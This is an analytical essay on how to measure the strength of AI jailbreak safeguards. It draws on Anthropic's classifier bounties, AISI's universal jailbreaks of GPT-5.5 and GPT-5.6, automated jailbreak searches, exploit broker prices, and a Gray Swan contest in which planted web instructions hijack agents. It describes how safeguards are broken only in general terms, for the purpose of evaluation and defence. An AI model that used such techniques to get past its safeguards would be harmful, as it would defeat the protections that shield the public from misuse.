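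The second measure, minimum discovery time, is the shortest time that anyone needed to find a high-risk vulnerability in a given system. It was 30 hours for the production version, the highest of the four. The minimum tends to fall as people find more vulnerabilities, even if each is just as hard to find. Suppose every discovery takes 30 hours on average, with the random spread that a constant rate implies. The quickest of 13 discoveries would then take about 2.3 hours (30/13) on average. The production version had only one discovery, so its minimum, average and maximum are all 30 hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the amount of testing affects its other measures more than it affects the discovery rate, which it treats as the main measure.

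The average discovery time has a similar weakness, because it covers only people who succeeded. In the oldest of the four designs, participants found four jailbreaks that passed on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. In the design with a single exchange classifier, they found one, which took 100 hours. These times exclude the work of everyone who found nothing. For the production version, the effort behind one high-risk vulnerability can be given as 30 hours, which is what one successful person spent, or as 1,736 hours, which is what the whole group spent.

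It is debatable how much a lesser break helps an attacker. In the prototype test, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports. Anthropic used this to illustrate why partial success may not be enough. If each step of a dangerous process has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, an attacker gets all the answers for a ten-step process only 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. But a jailbreak that works on one question will often work on similar ones, which makes complete success more likely than 0.6%. The questions also varied in difficulty, with only four reports succeeding on the hardest and more than thirty on the easiest.

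### Why some attackers need hours and others never succeed

Anthropic's results for the two-stage version show how much the outcome of testing depends on who is attacking. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model gives. But Anthropic adds in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The original participants would not have found these jailbreaks in any plausible number of extra hours.

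If the rate of success is constant, every hour of attack is equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that one attacker in 500 is an expert who needs ten hours on average to succeed, and that everyone else always fails. A group of 183 people has a 69% chance of containing no expert, in which case it will find nothing, whether it spends 3,000 hours or 30,000. If 10,000 people attack the system after its release, about 20 of them will be experts, and one of those may succeed on the first day.

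It is therefore safer to count people as well as hours. If none of 183 people succeeded, the reasoning that gave 3/*T* also gives an upper limit of 3/183, or 1.6%, for the share of similar people who could succeed with similar effort. Among 10,000 such attackers, that would be up to about 160 people. This limit still assumes that later attackers resemble the testers. Anthropic chose participants partly on their answers to questions about ethics, which the attackers it most worries about would presumably answer badly.

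The first edition of the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a 40-fold difference in effort between two searches for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. An expert took about 10 minutes to break the first system and more than seven hours to break the second, newer one. The expert spent the 10 minutes finding and applying an attack that was already public, whereas the second system required a new one. The short time is therefore mainly evidence that the first developer hadn't blocked a known attack, and it gives little indication of how long finding a new one would have taken.

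Each of these times is also a single observation. If discoveries come at random and at a constant rate, one search that took seven hours is compatible with an average of about two to 280 hours. The times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. Because one attack was public and the other was new, the second system probably was stronger, but the factor of 40 could easily have been 10 or 100. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI called time-to-attack a "pretty rough metric" and said that the institute was working on better ones.

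The time a jailbreak takes also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of request. The AI Security Institute found similar gaps between companies and between hosted models and those with released weights. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and the institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences. All of Anthropic's classifier tests concerned weapons of mass destruction, so the hours spent on them are not evidence about safeguards against other misuse, such as ransomware.

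In more recent tests of cyber safeguards, AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reported that AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version it had was misconfigured. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for that model in every round of testing, often within hours. These times can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biological misuse, since cyber safeguards have to allow a lot of legitimate work that looks similar to misuse. But they are not evidence that experts now need hundreds of hours.

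AISI's experts had help that an ordinary attacker lacks. As they attacked, OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts. An outsider with the same skill would need longer, perhaps much longer. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop something like the seven-hour attack. Its times therefore underestimate how long amateurs would need, but they may be about right for a well-funded group that has studied the safeguards for months.

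### Learning during the test

Attackers also improve with practice. In the seven-day public test, all four participants who got through all eight questions did so on the sixth or seventh day. If successes had come at a constant rate and people had worked the same number of hours each day, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would have been (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%.

The most likely explanation is that participants learned as they went, helped by a format in which they worked through the questions one level at a time. Anthropic also announced a cash prize on the third day, which may have brought in more effort later in the week. Whatever the cause, the result depended heavily on when the test ended. If Anthropic had planned a five-day test, it could have reported about 2,600 hours without a universal jailbreak, and the calculation would have given a limit of about 1.1 per 1,000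 hours. Readers could not have told from that report that someone would succeed two days later.

A short test of a new safeguard may fall entirely within a quiet period like the honeymoon after a software release. Testers who return for each new model have a head start, and OpenAI says many of its outside red-teamers build up knowledge of its safeguards from one launch to the next. Returning testers can probably do in an hour what would take a newcomer several, so a developer that reports total hours should say how many came from people who had attacked its earlier systems.

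### When programs do the searching

Automation changes the discovery rate more abruptly than practice does. It also makes hours a poor unit, because a program can send thousands of queries unattended. The hours in Anthropic's prototype test were overwhelmingly manual. When Anthropic excluded queries sent much faster than a person could manage, its estimate changed by fewer than 150 hours. The limit of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours therefore applies to people typing, and we can infer very little from it about people running search programs.

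Counting queries measures attack effort a little better than counting hours. A program that sends one query every ten seconds sends 8,640 a day and would match the 198,000 queries in the test of Anthropic's production version in about 23 days. In a real deployment, account monitoring should detect a single user sending that many, though it might not detect fifty accounts each sending a fiftieth of them. Queries aren't equivalent either, because a program that learns from each refusal gets more out of a thousand queries than one that sends the same thousand templates to every model.

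Developers can automate the search too. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard graphics processor, looking for universal jailbreaks, which is equivalent to running about 80 processors for a year. There is no fixed rate for converting processor hours into hours of human attention, so this total doesn't show that OpenAI's search was 700 times as thorough as the thousand-hour Fable 5 bounty. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in hours.

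The automated search was still useful. OpenAI took the best jailbreak the search found and measured how many tasks in CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skills, an attacker could complete with it. With blocking switched off, the attacker completed 83.0%, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so this jailbreak barely weakened the model. Other jailbreaks can weaken a model much more. According to Anthropic, two attacks on its older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. With OpenAI's safeguards switched on, the attacker completed 10% of the CyberGym tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The 0% is good evidence that the repair worked, but it applies only to that one jailbreak.

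In February 2026, UK AISI announced that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks in classifier systems that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed. A new search method like this makes earlier test results out of date even if the safeguards haven't changed, as each new fuzzer did for Linux's USB drivers. If the method finds jailbreaks 50 times as fast per hour of an attacker's time, a limit of one jailbreak per 1,000 hours becomes one per 20 hours. Developers that publish a limit should therefore name the tools the testers had, and repeat the test when much better ones appear.

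### Test conditions and real attacks

Most tests make some parts of an attack easier than they would be in real life. For its work with AISI on biological safeguards, OpenAI provided prototypes and switched off certain mitigations and enforcement so that testers could examine one part of the system at a time. Testers could trigger the classifiers repeatedly without having their accounts suspended. The automatic grader in Anthropic's public test gave attackers feedback that they could otherwise get only by following dangerous instructions and seeing whether they worked.

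Other conditions make a test harder than a real attack. Developers usually give testers special access instead of ordinary customer accounts, and testers don't steal a vetted organisation's password or open many accounts under false names. The developer decides when testing ends, while a patient attacker can keep a partial jailbreak for months and retry it after every update. The attacker may also benefit from a mistake like the one that let through 128 extra tokens. Anthropic concluded from its later tests that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks and that developers need to test the complete system.

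These differences don't predictably cancel out. The extra help probably matters more when testing whether an expert can find a jailbreak at all, and the restrictions matter more when testing whether someone can use it for weeks without losing access. A total number of hours covers only the first question. To test the second, a small group would have to attack the live service through ordinary accounts for several months, with the developer's permission but without the knowledge of the staff who monitor accounts.

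### When a falling discovery rate is real

A developer that lets testers report smaller breaks, and fixes them as they come in, can learn something from the order in which they arrive. Software engineers use reliability growth models for this, such as the one behind the falling discovery rate that Rescorla looked for. Written as a running total, it is

μ(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)),

where μ(*t*) is the expected number of flaws found after *t* hours of testing, *a* is the total number there to find, and *b* is again the hazard rate for each one. The curve rises quickly at first and flattens as it approaches *a*.

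Suppose a red team works 250 hours a week and finds eight jailbreaks in its first week, then four, two and one in the next three, and the developer fixes each of them. The model fits these counts perfectly with *a* = 16 and *b* = 0.0028 per hour. The team has found 15 of the estimated 16 jailbreaks, and another week of work has an even chance of finding the last one.

The same counts could come from a team that is losing interest.

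| Week | Jailbreaks found | Steady team: hours | Steady team: found per 100 hours | Tiring team: hours | Tiring team: found per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 250 | 3.2 | 250 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 250 | 1.6 | 125 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 250 | 0.8 | 63 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 250 | 0.4 | 31 | 3.2 |

The team that is getting tired finds jailbreaks just as easily in the fourth week as in the first, so the fixes have made no difference. If it went back to 250 hours, it would find about eight more jailbreaks. A developer that plotted discoveries by calendar week would see the same reassuring curve for both teams.

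Recording hours is not enough, because people can log 250 hours a week while trying variations on ideas that have already failed, and the best testers may leave once they have won the largest reward. A falling rate of discovery reflects a shrinking supply of jailbreaks if the team's skill, tools and effort stay about the same and each fix blocks the jailbreak along with its rewordings. The developer can check by bringing in a second team of similar skill. If that team finds one jailbreak in its first 250 hours, the supply is probably running out, whereas finding eight would mean the first team had run out of ideas.

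The model also assumes that discoveries come fastest at the start, so it fits the public test of Anthropic's classifiers poorly. All the complete successes in that test came at the end, and Anthropic fixed nothing during the week. The model can't be fitted at all to a test that found nothing, because zero discoveries are equally compatible with a small *a* and a small *b*. The safeguard may have hardly any universal jailbreaks left, or it may have many that the testers were unlikely to find.

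AISI's work on GPT-5.6 came closer to what the model requires, because the same institute attacked the system repeatedly and OpenAI improved it after each set of findings. If the fixes had been using up a limited supply of weaknesses, each round should have taken longer than the one before, and eventually a round should have found nothing. Every round produced a universal jailbreak, and AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI hasn't published how many hours each round took, so the jailbreaks may have been getting harder to find. With those hours, readers could start to tell whether the fixes were using up the supply or hardly shrinking it.

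## What exploit prices and jailbreak bounties measure

Money might be a better unit than hours of failed attacks for measuring how hard a system is to break, because hours are hard to compare between testers. A system whose working exploit sells for $1 million is presumably harder to break than one whose exploit sells for $1,000, though the price also depends on who wants to buy, who is able to sell and how long the exploit will keep working. Exploit brokers publish prices that can be compared this way, and AI developers offer jailbreak bounties that look like prices.

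### The cost to break a system

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) defined the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers already did the same for ciphers, estimating what an attacker would have to spend using the cheapest tools and the best known techniques. In Schechter's example, a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

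A company can estimate the cost of breaking a product by offering money for exploits or vulnerabilities. To set an upper limit for a competitor's product, it buys one working exploit. If a tester sells it for $20,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so breaking the product costs no more than that. To set a lower limit for its own product, the company offers a fixed reward for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. If nobody claims a $50,000 reward any more, presumably nobody can find another flaw for less.

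Only the lower limit resembles a robustness claim, and it depends on demanding conditions. Anyone with the necessary skill must be able to claim the reward at any time and must trust the company to pay. The reward must also exceed what criminals offer. RSA, a cryptography company, came close to meeting these conditions when it offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break keys of the kind its system used.

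Even a perfect standing offer attracts only people willing to sell. If a company offers $50,000 for a flaw, an intelligence agency might find one for $10,000 and keep it, and the company would wrongly conclude that its product costs at least $50,000 to break. An unclaimed prize may also mean that few skilled people tried to win it. eWeek's *Hacker Challenges Are an Extremely Poor Testing Technique* objected that such contests give companies almost free labour and let them call a product unbeaten if no one succeeds.

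Buying exploits is one way to put a price on security. In a 2005 talk, *Vulnerability markets*, Böhme observed that the trade in zero-day exploits was neither structured nor liquid, meaning buyers and sellers could not easily find each other and agree on a price. In *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2006), Böhme made a first attempt to classify what people called vulnerability markets. Miller lists Böhme's five types in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007): challenges with a prize, auctions, brokers, insurance against attacks, and exploit derivatives.

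An exploit derivative is a contract that pays a fixed sum if a particular security event happens. Suppose a contract pays $100 if someone publicly demonstrates a universal jailbreak of a named model before the end of the year. If people trade it at $30, they think the chance is roughly 30%. The contract's deadline would supply the time period that developers leave out of their robustness claims. But someone who found a jailbreak could buy many contracts and then publish the jailbreak to collect the money. Miller saw this as an advantage for researchers, but it would be a bad incentive if the developer had not yet blocked the jailbreak. Miller also doubted that such a market would attract enough traders.

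### Advertised prices and paid prices

The highest exploit prices are for a full chain, a series of exploits that together take control of a device. A zero-click chain works without the victim doing anything. Most published prices for these chains are offers from brokers, who buy exploits and resell them, mainly to governments.

Zerodium broke with the trade's habit of secrecy by publishing its prices in November 2015, as Security Affairs reported in *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*. Those prices are now mainly of historical interest. *Edge Under Siege*, a study by the security company TrendAI, collected Zerodium's last known prices and the lists that other brokers had online in early 2026. One of those lists is from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates whose earlier offers appear in SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day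 Exploits*. SecurityWeek also reported much higher offers from Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Manufacturers also pay for flaws in their own products, and Apple doubled its top award in November 2025 (Apple, 2025).

| Date | Buyer | What the money is for | Amount | Advertised or paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last known list | Zerodium | Zero-click Android chain | Up to $2.5 million | Advertised |
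| 2019 | Crowdfense | Full chain for Android or iOS | Up to $3 million | Advertised |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | Its highest offer | Up to $20 million | Advertised |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Zero-click chain sent by text message | Up to $9 million | Advertised |
| Early 2026 | Crowdfense | Zero-click iOS chain | $5–7 million | Advertised |
| From November 2025 | Apple | Zero-click chain | Up to $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses | Advertised |
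| 2020–2025 | Apple | Reports from more than 800 researchers | Over $35 million in total | Paid |
| 2022–2025 | Operation Zero | At least eight stolen exploit components | About $1.3 million in total | Paid |

Apple has paid researchers an average of roughly $44,000 each, although several reports earned $500,000. The top award is therefore a poor guide to what a typical finder earns.

The last row comes from a criminal case. Peter Williams, an executive at the American defence contractor Trenchant, stole exploit components from his employer and sold them to Operation Zero. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia said in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* that the contracts were worth up to $4 million and that Williams received $1.3 million. The US government sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026, on the day of the sentencing.

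*What Is a Bug Worth?*, an analysis of the exploit trade, contrasts Operation Zero's $20 million ceiling with the roughly $162,000 that Williams received per exploit. This exaggerates the gap, because nobody has shown that the stolen components belonged in the $20 million category, and the contracts would have paid about $500,000 each on average if Williams had received every payment. According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*, one contract was for $2 million, the same amount as a bounty the broker had advertised three months earlier. The advertisement was therefore a fair guide to what the broker would agree to pay, but a worse guide to what Williams received, because his total of $1.3 million was less than the value of that one contract.

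Williams's prices are also poor evidence of what the exploits cost to develop, because he stole them and could profit at almost any price. When the FBI confronted him, he estimated that losing two of the tools had cost Trenchant about $35 million.

Brokers' published prices can be too low or too high. One firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times Zerodium's published prices, and Operation Zero's chief executive said its rivals were probably paying more than the prices on their outdated lists. But other people in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that sellers and brokers often exaggerate prices to anyone who might publish them. In 2017, most sales to governments were for $50,000 to $100,000, and even the rarest exploits seldom reached $1 million.

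Crowdfense's top offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024. Phones probably did get harder to break over that period, and Apple describes several new defences that make exploits more expensive to develop, but the rise doesn't show that phones became three times as hard to break. Governments may also have wanted more exploits, or Crowdfense may have wanted publicity. An advertised maximum isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, especially when nobody knows how many exploits Crowdfense bought at that price.

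Price differences between products are somewhat easier to interpret. Crowdfense offered $100,000 for an exploit that takes over a Cisco or Fortinet firewall remotely, at most a fiftieth of its price for a zero-click iPhone chain. TrendAI calls exploits for such devices underpriced, because one exploit can let a spy into hundreds of organisations. An obvious explanation is that these exploits are much easier to find. If so, the low price reflects weak security but is almost no guide to the damage an attack could do.

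### What the price of an exploit includes

Ablon and Bogart estimated the labour cost of developing an exploit. They assumed a salary of $150,000, added 40% for the employer's other costs and divided by 261 working days, which gives about $805 a day. Finding a vulnerability took about 21 working days and building the exploit about 16, so the labour cost roughly $29,900. This estimate is well below the usual sale price, partly because it leaves out searches that found nothing. If only one search in three succeeded, the labour would cost about $64,000, which is within the usual price range.

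Buyers care less about this labour than about what the exploit will do. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, the exploit developer Mark Dowd said that vulnerabilities are not interchangeable and that their appeal depends on the customer's mission and many technical details. Miller, who tried to sell two exploits, lists details such as how many people use the program, whether the exploit works on many versions of it, how reliable the exploit is, and how many others know about the flaw.

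A simple formula shows how several of these factors combine:

value to the buyer = *r* × *v* × *L*

Here *r* is the share of attempts that succeed, *v* is what a month of perfectly reliable access is worth to the buyer, which depends partly on the number of useful targets, and *L* is the expected number of months before the exploit stops working. If *r* is 90%, *v* is $10,000 and the exploit lasts 6.9 years (RAND's average), it is worth about $745,000. If the maker repairs the flaw after two weeks on average, the exploit is worth about $4,000, even if it took as much work to find.

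Nobody knows *L* in advance. Miller warned that an exploit's value can drop to almost nothing overnight if someone else announces the flaw or an unrelated update breaks the exploit. Selling an exploit took one to two months, and sometimes more than four. Difficulty also affects the price here, because others will probably take longer to discover a flaw that is hard to find.

Williams's contracts dealt with this uncertainty by spreading the payments out. For one exploit, Operation Zero agreed to pay $300,000 initially and then two later payments of $100,000 each. Another contract included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Later payments generally depended on the code continuing to work, so the seller carried some of the risk that it would stop. The headline price is therefore a maximum, and the expected payment is lower.

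Buyers pay more for exclusivity because each additional user makes the flaw more likely to be discovered. But a seller still knows the flaw after selling it, and Miller found no good way for a buyer to prevent a second sale. Buyers also resell. Williams wrote code, sold it to the Russians, and later discovered that a South Korean broker was using it.

The seller also has to prove that the exploit works without describing it in enough detail to give it away. Miller wrote in 2007 that, with so little information, a fair price for an Internet Explorer flaw might be anywhere between $5,000 and $250,000. With a range that wide, prices can't measure security very precisely.

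### What jailbreaks earn

Jailbreak prizes are smaller than the top exploit prices. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in its first classifier bounty, and nobody earned the full amount. It then paid a total of $55,000 to the four winners of its public challenge in February 2025. In May, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers.

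The largest recent prize fund, $300,000, is for hijacking AI agents rather than for jailbreaks. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, launched the contest in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI were paying for the prizes. Contestants hide instructions in a web page or forum post to hijack an AI agent that reads it while working for someone else. The victim is the agent's user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and wants help the model is meant to refuse. The $300,000 is also the total for the whole contest, not the price of one successful attack.

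OpenAI's largest advertised bounty, $172,000, is for ordinary software flaws in products such as ChatGPT. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a base reward of up to $30,000 for critical flaws and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, with bonuses making up the rest. A missing access check that exposed strangers' conversations would belong in this program. Because the $172,000 maximum is not the price of a jailbreak, comparing it with Anthropic's $25,000 does not show which company's safeguards are stronger.

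None of the three Anthropic offers comes close to meeting Schechter's conditions. The May 2025 program was by invitation only, so that Anthropic could respond to submissions quickly, and it closed on May 18. Someone who found a jailbreak without an invitation, or after that date, could not have claimed the prize. Anthropic moved the participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4 on May 22, so the offers have continued in some form, but each applied to a different system.

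Fixing every reported flaw until the reports stop is also harder for jailbreaks than for software vulnerabilities, because people can keep rewording a jailbreak. A developer that paid for each rewording would soon run out of money. If it pays only for new techniques, whether the reports stop depends on how it defines "new".

Competition between buyers is also limited for jailbreaks. A researcher can sell a phone exploit to Apple, to one of several brokers or to a government, but the main legitimate buyer of a jailbreak is the model's developer, which sets the reward and judges the submissions. The developer can run the prompt itself, so judging avoids the distrust that Miller described. But when one buyer sets the price, it mostly reflects that buyer's budget.

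### The labour behind a $15,000 prize

Participants in Anthropic's first classifier bounty spent at least 3,000 hours trying to win it. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, that is $300,000 of labour, or 20 times the top prize. They still didn't produce a break, so the prize does not measure the cost of one.

The expected return for an individual also looks poor. The 183 active participants spent about 16 hours each, worth $1,640 at the same wage. Trying for a $15,000 prize pays only if the chance of winning exceeds 1,640/15,000, or about 11%. Using Anthropic's central estimate of 4,720 total hours, the time per participant rises to 26 hours and the break-even chance to 17%. If participants had found universal jailbreaks at the rate seen in the later public test (one per 3,700 hours), each would have had less than a 0.5% chance of finding one in 16 hours.

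People evidently took part for reasons other than the prize, such as curiosity, reputation or the hope of a job. Anthropic paid $55,000 in the public challenge, or about $15 for each hour participants spent. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that the best performer on its original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking models. When people work partly for fun, a small prize can attract a great deal of effort, and the developer learns more than it would if they worked only for the money.

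Suppose, though, that testers did work only for money. A tester who finds λ jailbreaks per hour and receives a prize *P* for each one earns λ*P* per hour on average. With a wage of *w* elsewhere, the tester should take part only if

λ*P* > *w*, or λ > *w*/*P*.

For a $15,000 prize and a wage of $100 an hour, the threshold is one jailbreak in 150 hours. Even if everyone with the right skills knew about the offer, an unclaimed prize would suggest only that none of them expected to find a jailbreak faster than that. The hours worked gave a much tighter limit of one in 1,000 hours. To get the same limit from the prize alone, Anthropic would have had to offer $100,000, and a limit of one in 100,000 hours would require $10 million.

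Schechter defines the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone, so it depends on the best attacker, not the average one. The $300,000 of labour is therefore not that cost either. The UK AI Security Institute's expert needed a little over seven hours to find a new universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one system. Even at $500 an hour, that is less than $4,000. The expert attacked a different system, and the institute's testers sometimes have inside help, so the figure does not apply to Anthropic's classifiers. But it shows that honest estimates can differ widely depending on whether they use a crowd's hours or a specialist's.

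Experts of this kind may never enter a bounty, like the outsiders who broke Anthropic's two-stage classifiers when bounty participants could not. Treating an unclaimed prize as the minimum cost of breaking that system would have overstated the cost, because the people who could break it for the least money were not competing.

### Why a jailbreak may be worth little

A jailbreak's value to a criminal lies in the model's help, since it gives no direct access to anyone's computer or money. The criminal may be able to get similar help from a model with published weights. According to Kahn, contestants in Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, often jailbroke open models from Chinese companies within minutes but took many hours to jailbreak models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

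Substitutes such as downloadable models limit what a jailbreak can sell for. Suppose an attacker values the best hosted model's help at $50,000 and a downloaded model's help at $45,000. The attacker should pay at most $5,000 for a jailbreak of the hosted model, however difficult it was to find. If the developer then releases a much more capable model, a jailbreak becomes more valuable even if the safeguards are no stronger. A rising price could therefore be a warning that more people have a reason to attack.

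Quick repair of hosted models lowers the price of a jailbreak through *L* in the formula. A price that is low for this reason is good for the developer because it means a jailbreak is a poor investment, but it is not evidence that the jailbreak was hard to find.

Jailbreaks are also easy to copy. Many are just text, and anyone who sees the text can use it or post it online. Anthropic's May 2025 announcement asked people to report universal jailbreaks for biological threats that they found on public platforms, where other attackers could get them for free. A jailbreak of a hosted model also passes through the developer's servers every time someone uses it, whereas a phone exploit can run on the victim's device without Apple ever seeing it. Each use gives the developer a copy of the jailbreak, so selling it to more buyers gives the developer more chances to notice it.

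These features would make illicit sales awkward. A seller who shows a buyer the prompt has given it away, and one who shows only the answers can't easily prove which model wrote them. A seller could instead keep the prompt secret and charge customers for answers. The price would also have to cover the model's fees, replacement accounts and the seller's legal risk, so it would not reveal what the jailbreak cost to find. A researcher would learn more from how long the service stayed in business than from its price.

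A low offer can thus be consistent with either weak or strong safeguards. Buyers may offer $500 because anyone can write a working jailbreak in an afternoon. They may also offer $500 for a jailbreak that takes an expert a month, because a downloaded model does the job nearly as well. In that case nobody will sell, and the only visible figure will be an offer far below the cost of producing the jailbreak. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know how many jailbreaks sold at that price.

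### How AI-written reports are changing bounties

A standing offer works only if the buyer can keep up with the reports, which became harder in 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month had doubled that year. Half of those that AI discovered let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, so many of these reports are worth having. In August, *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) described the future of the exploit market as one of the most hotly debated topics in the trade, amid talk of a glut of AI-generated vulnerabilities.

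GitHub, the code-hosting company, split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme after what Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, called a flood of such reports. AI makes reports easy to write, but someone at the company still has to check whether each one is true. A private scheme reduces that work by limiting who can submit. It also makes an absence of new reports weaker evidence of security, because the company may have excluded the person who would have found the next flaw.

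OpenAI responded differently in November 2026, more than quadrupling, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. It also began to multiply the reward for high-quality reports. It explained that a reliable demonstration of the flaw helps its engineers develop a fix. Rewards rose even though AI had made flaws cheaper to find, so they don't simply follow the cost of the search. OpenAI probably wants skilled people to keep looking and to do more of the checking themselves.

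The cost of finding a flaw can fall very quickly. Xint, a company that sells AI security testing, asked seven widely available models to find one critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the best earlier model had spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and by September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

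The test slightly overstates the models' ability, since Xint already knew that the flaw was there. A real attacker also has to pay for searches of code that turns out to be sound, and then has to build an exploit. RAND estimates labour costs of about $17,300 to find a vulnerability and $12,700 to build the exploit. If AI eliminated only the search cost, an exploit would cost less than half as much as before. A $50,000 reward that went unclaimed in May would then be weak evidence about the cost of breaking the same program in September.

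Jailbreak bounties may handle large numbers of reports better, because a developer can automatically test each submitted prompt on a fixed list of questions. But automatic judges make mistakes, and software that submits thousands of prompts will trigger some of them. Someone would still have to read the prompts that appear to work and decide which are new.

The supply of human testers may be shrinking. Gray Swan's community has about 15,000 members, and its chief executive said it would be getting smaller without the company's efforts to keep people engaged. Attacking agents takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot did, so fewer people are able and willing to try. Larger prizes may therefore reflect a shortage of testers as well as stronger safeguards.

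### A bounty that would reveal more

Schechter proposed starting with a low reward and raising it until somebody claims it. Suppose the reward rises by $1,000 a week, and finding a flaw would cost the best tester $12,000 and the next best $20,000. The best tester gains by waiting after the reward passes $12,000, but risks losing it to the rival if it goes much above $20,000. The company pays something between the two costs and learns roughly how hard its product is to break. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) argues that this arrangement is best understood as an auction, and uses auction theory to improve its design and protect it against manipulation.

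An AI developer could run such an auction on its live service. It would have to let anyone register, keep the list of test questions fixed, and publish the reward and the number of participants at each date. The reward at the first successful claim would be an upper limit on the cost of breaking that version of the system, even though the value of a hobbyist's time is hard to estimate. A reward that reached $200,000 with hundreds of capable people competing would be far better evidence that the system is hard to break than an unclaimed $15,000 prize in a two-month, invitation-only contest.

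The result would go out of date quickly. Each time the developer retrained its classifiers or testers gained a better search program, the old price would no longer apply, and the auction would have to start again from a low reward. Testers might also delay reporting a jailbreak while the reward climbed, which would expose users of the live service for longer. The developer could limit this delay by raising the reward quickly and offering nothing for a jailbreak that its own staff found first.

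## Detection, repair and the time a safeguard stays broken

People will probably find universal jailbreaks in any widely used model, so the harm depends largely on how long each one keeps working. The exposure window runs from when an attacker first has a working attack until someone blocks it. Even if a developer fixes every jailbreak within a day of hearing about it, some may have already worked for months.

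### From the first attack to the installed patch

Suppose thieves discover a flaw in a program for reading documents and start emailing files that exploit it. Months later, an antivirus company notices the files and tells the program's maker. The maker traces the flaw, writes a patch and releases it with a description of the flaw. Users then have to install the patch, and the thieves can keep attacking anyone who hasn't.

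The period before anyone notices is the hardest to measure. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, reconstructed it from records that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers. The records listed the program files each computer had downloaded, including files not yet known to be malicious. Once a flaw was public and Symantec had identified files that exploited it, Bilge and Dumitras searched the old records for those files. A download dated before the disclosure meant attackers had used the flaw as a zero-day.

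They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks ran for 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, and for 312 days on average. Attackers used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the computers, which probably helped them stay hidden. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

These attacks date from 2008 to 2011. Bilge and Dumitras treat the durations as lower bounds because some attacks may have begun before the records did. Their method also missed most of the 43 zero-days that Symantec's analysts identified in those years, and it can't detect a flaw that nobody has disclosed. The best-hidden attacks are therefore the most likely to be missing from the average.

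Two current measures of how fast attackers exploit flaws seem to conflict. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's security consultancy Mandiant, estimates that exploitation in 2025 began an average of seven days before the patch. In 2018, it began an average of 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. But *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation. Attackers had exploited only 23% of its 495 flaws by the day of publication.

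Both can be right, because one very early exploit can make the mean negative even when most exploitation comes after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit four flaws 20 days after the patch and a fifth flaw 115 days before it. The mean time from patch to exploitation is minus seven days, but the median is plus 20. Kutscher's conclusion that exploitation routinely comes before the patch therefore needs more support than a negative mean.

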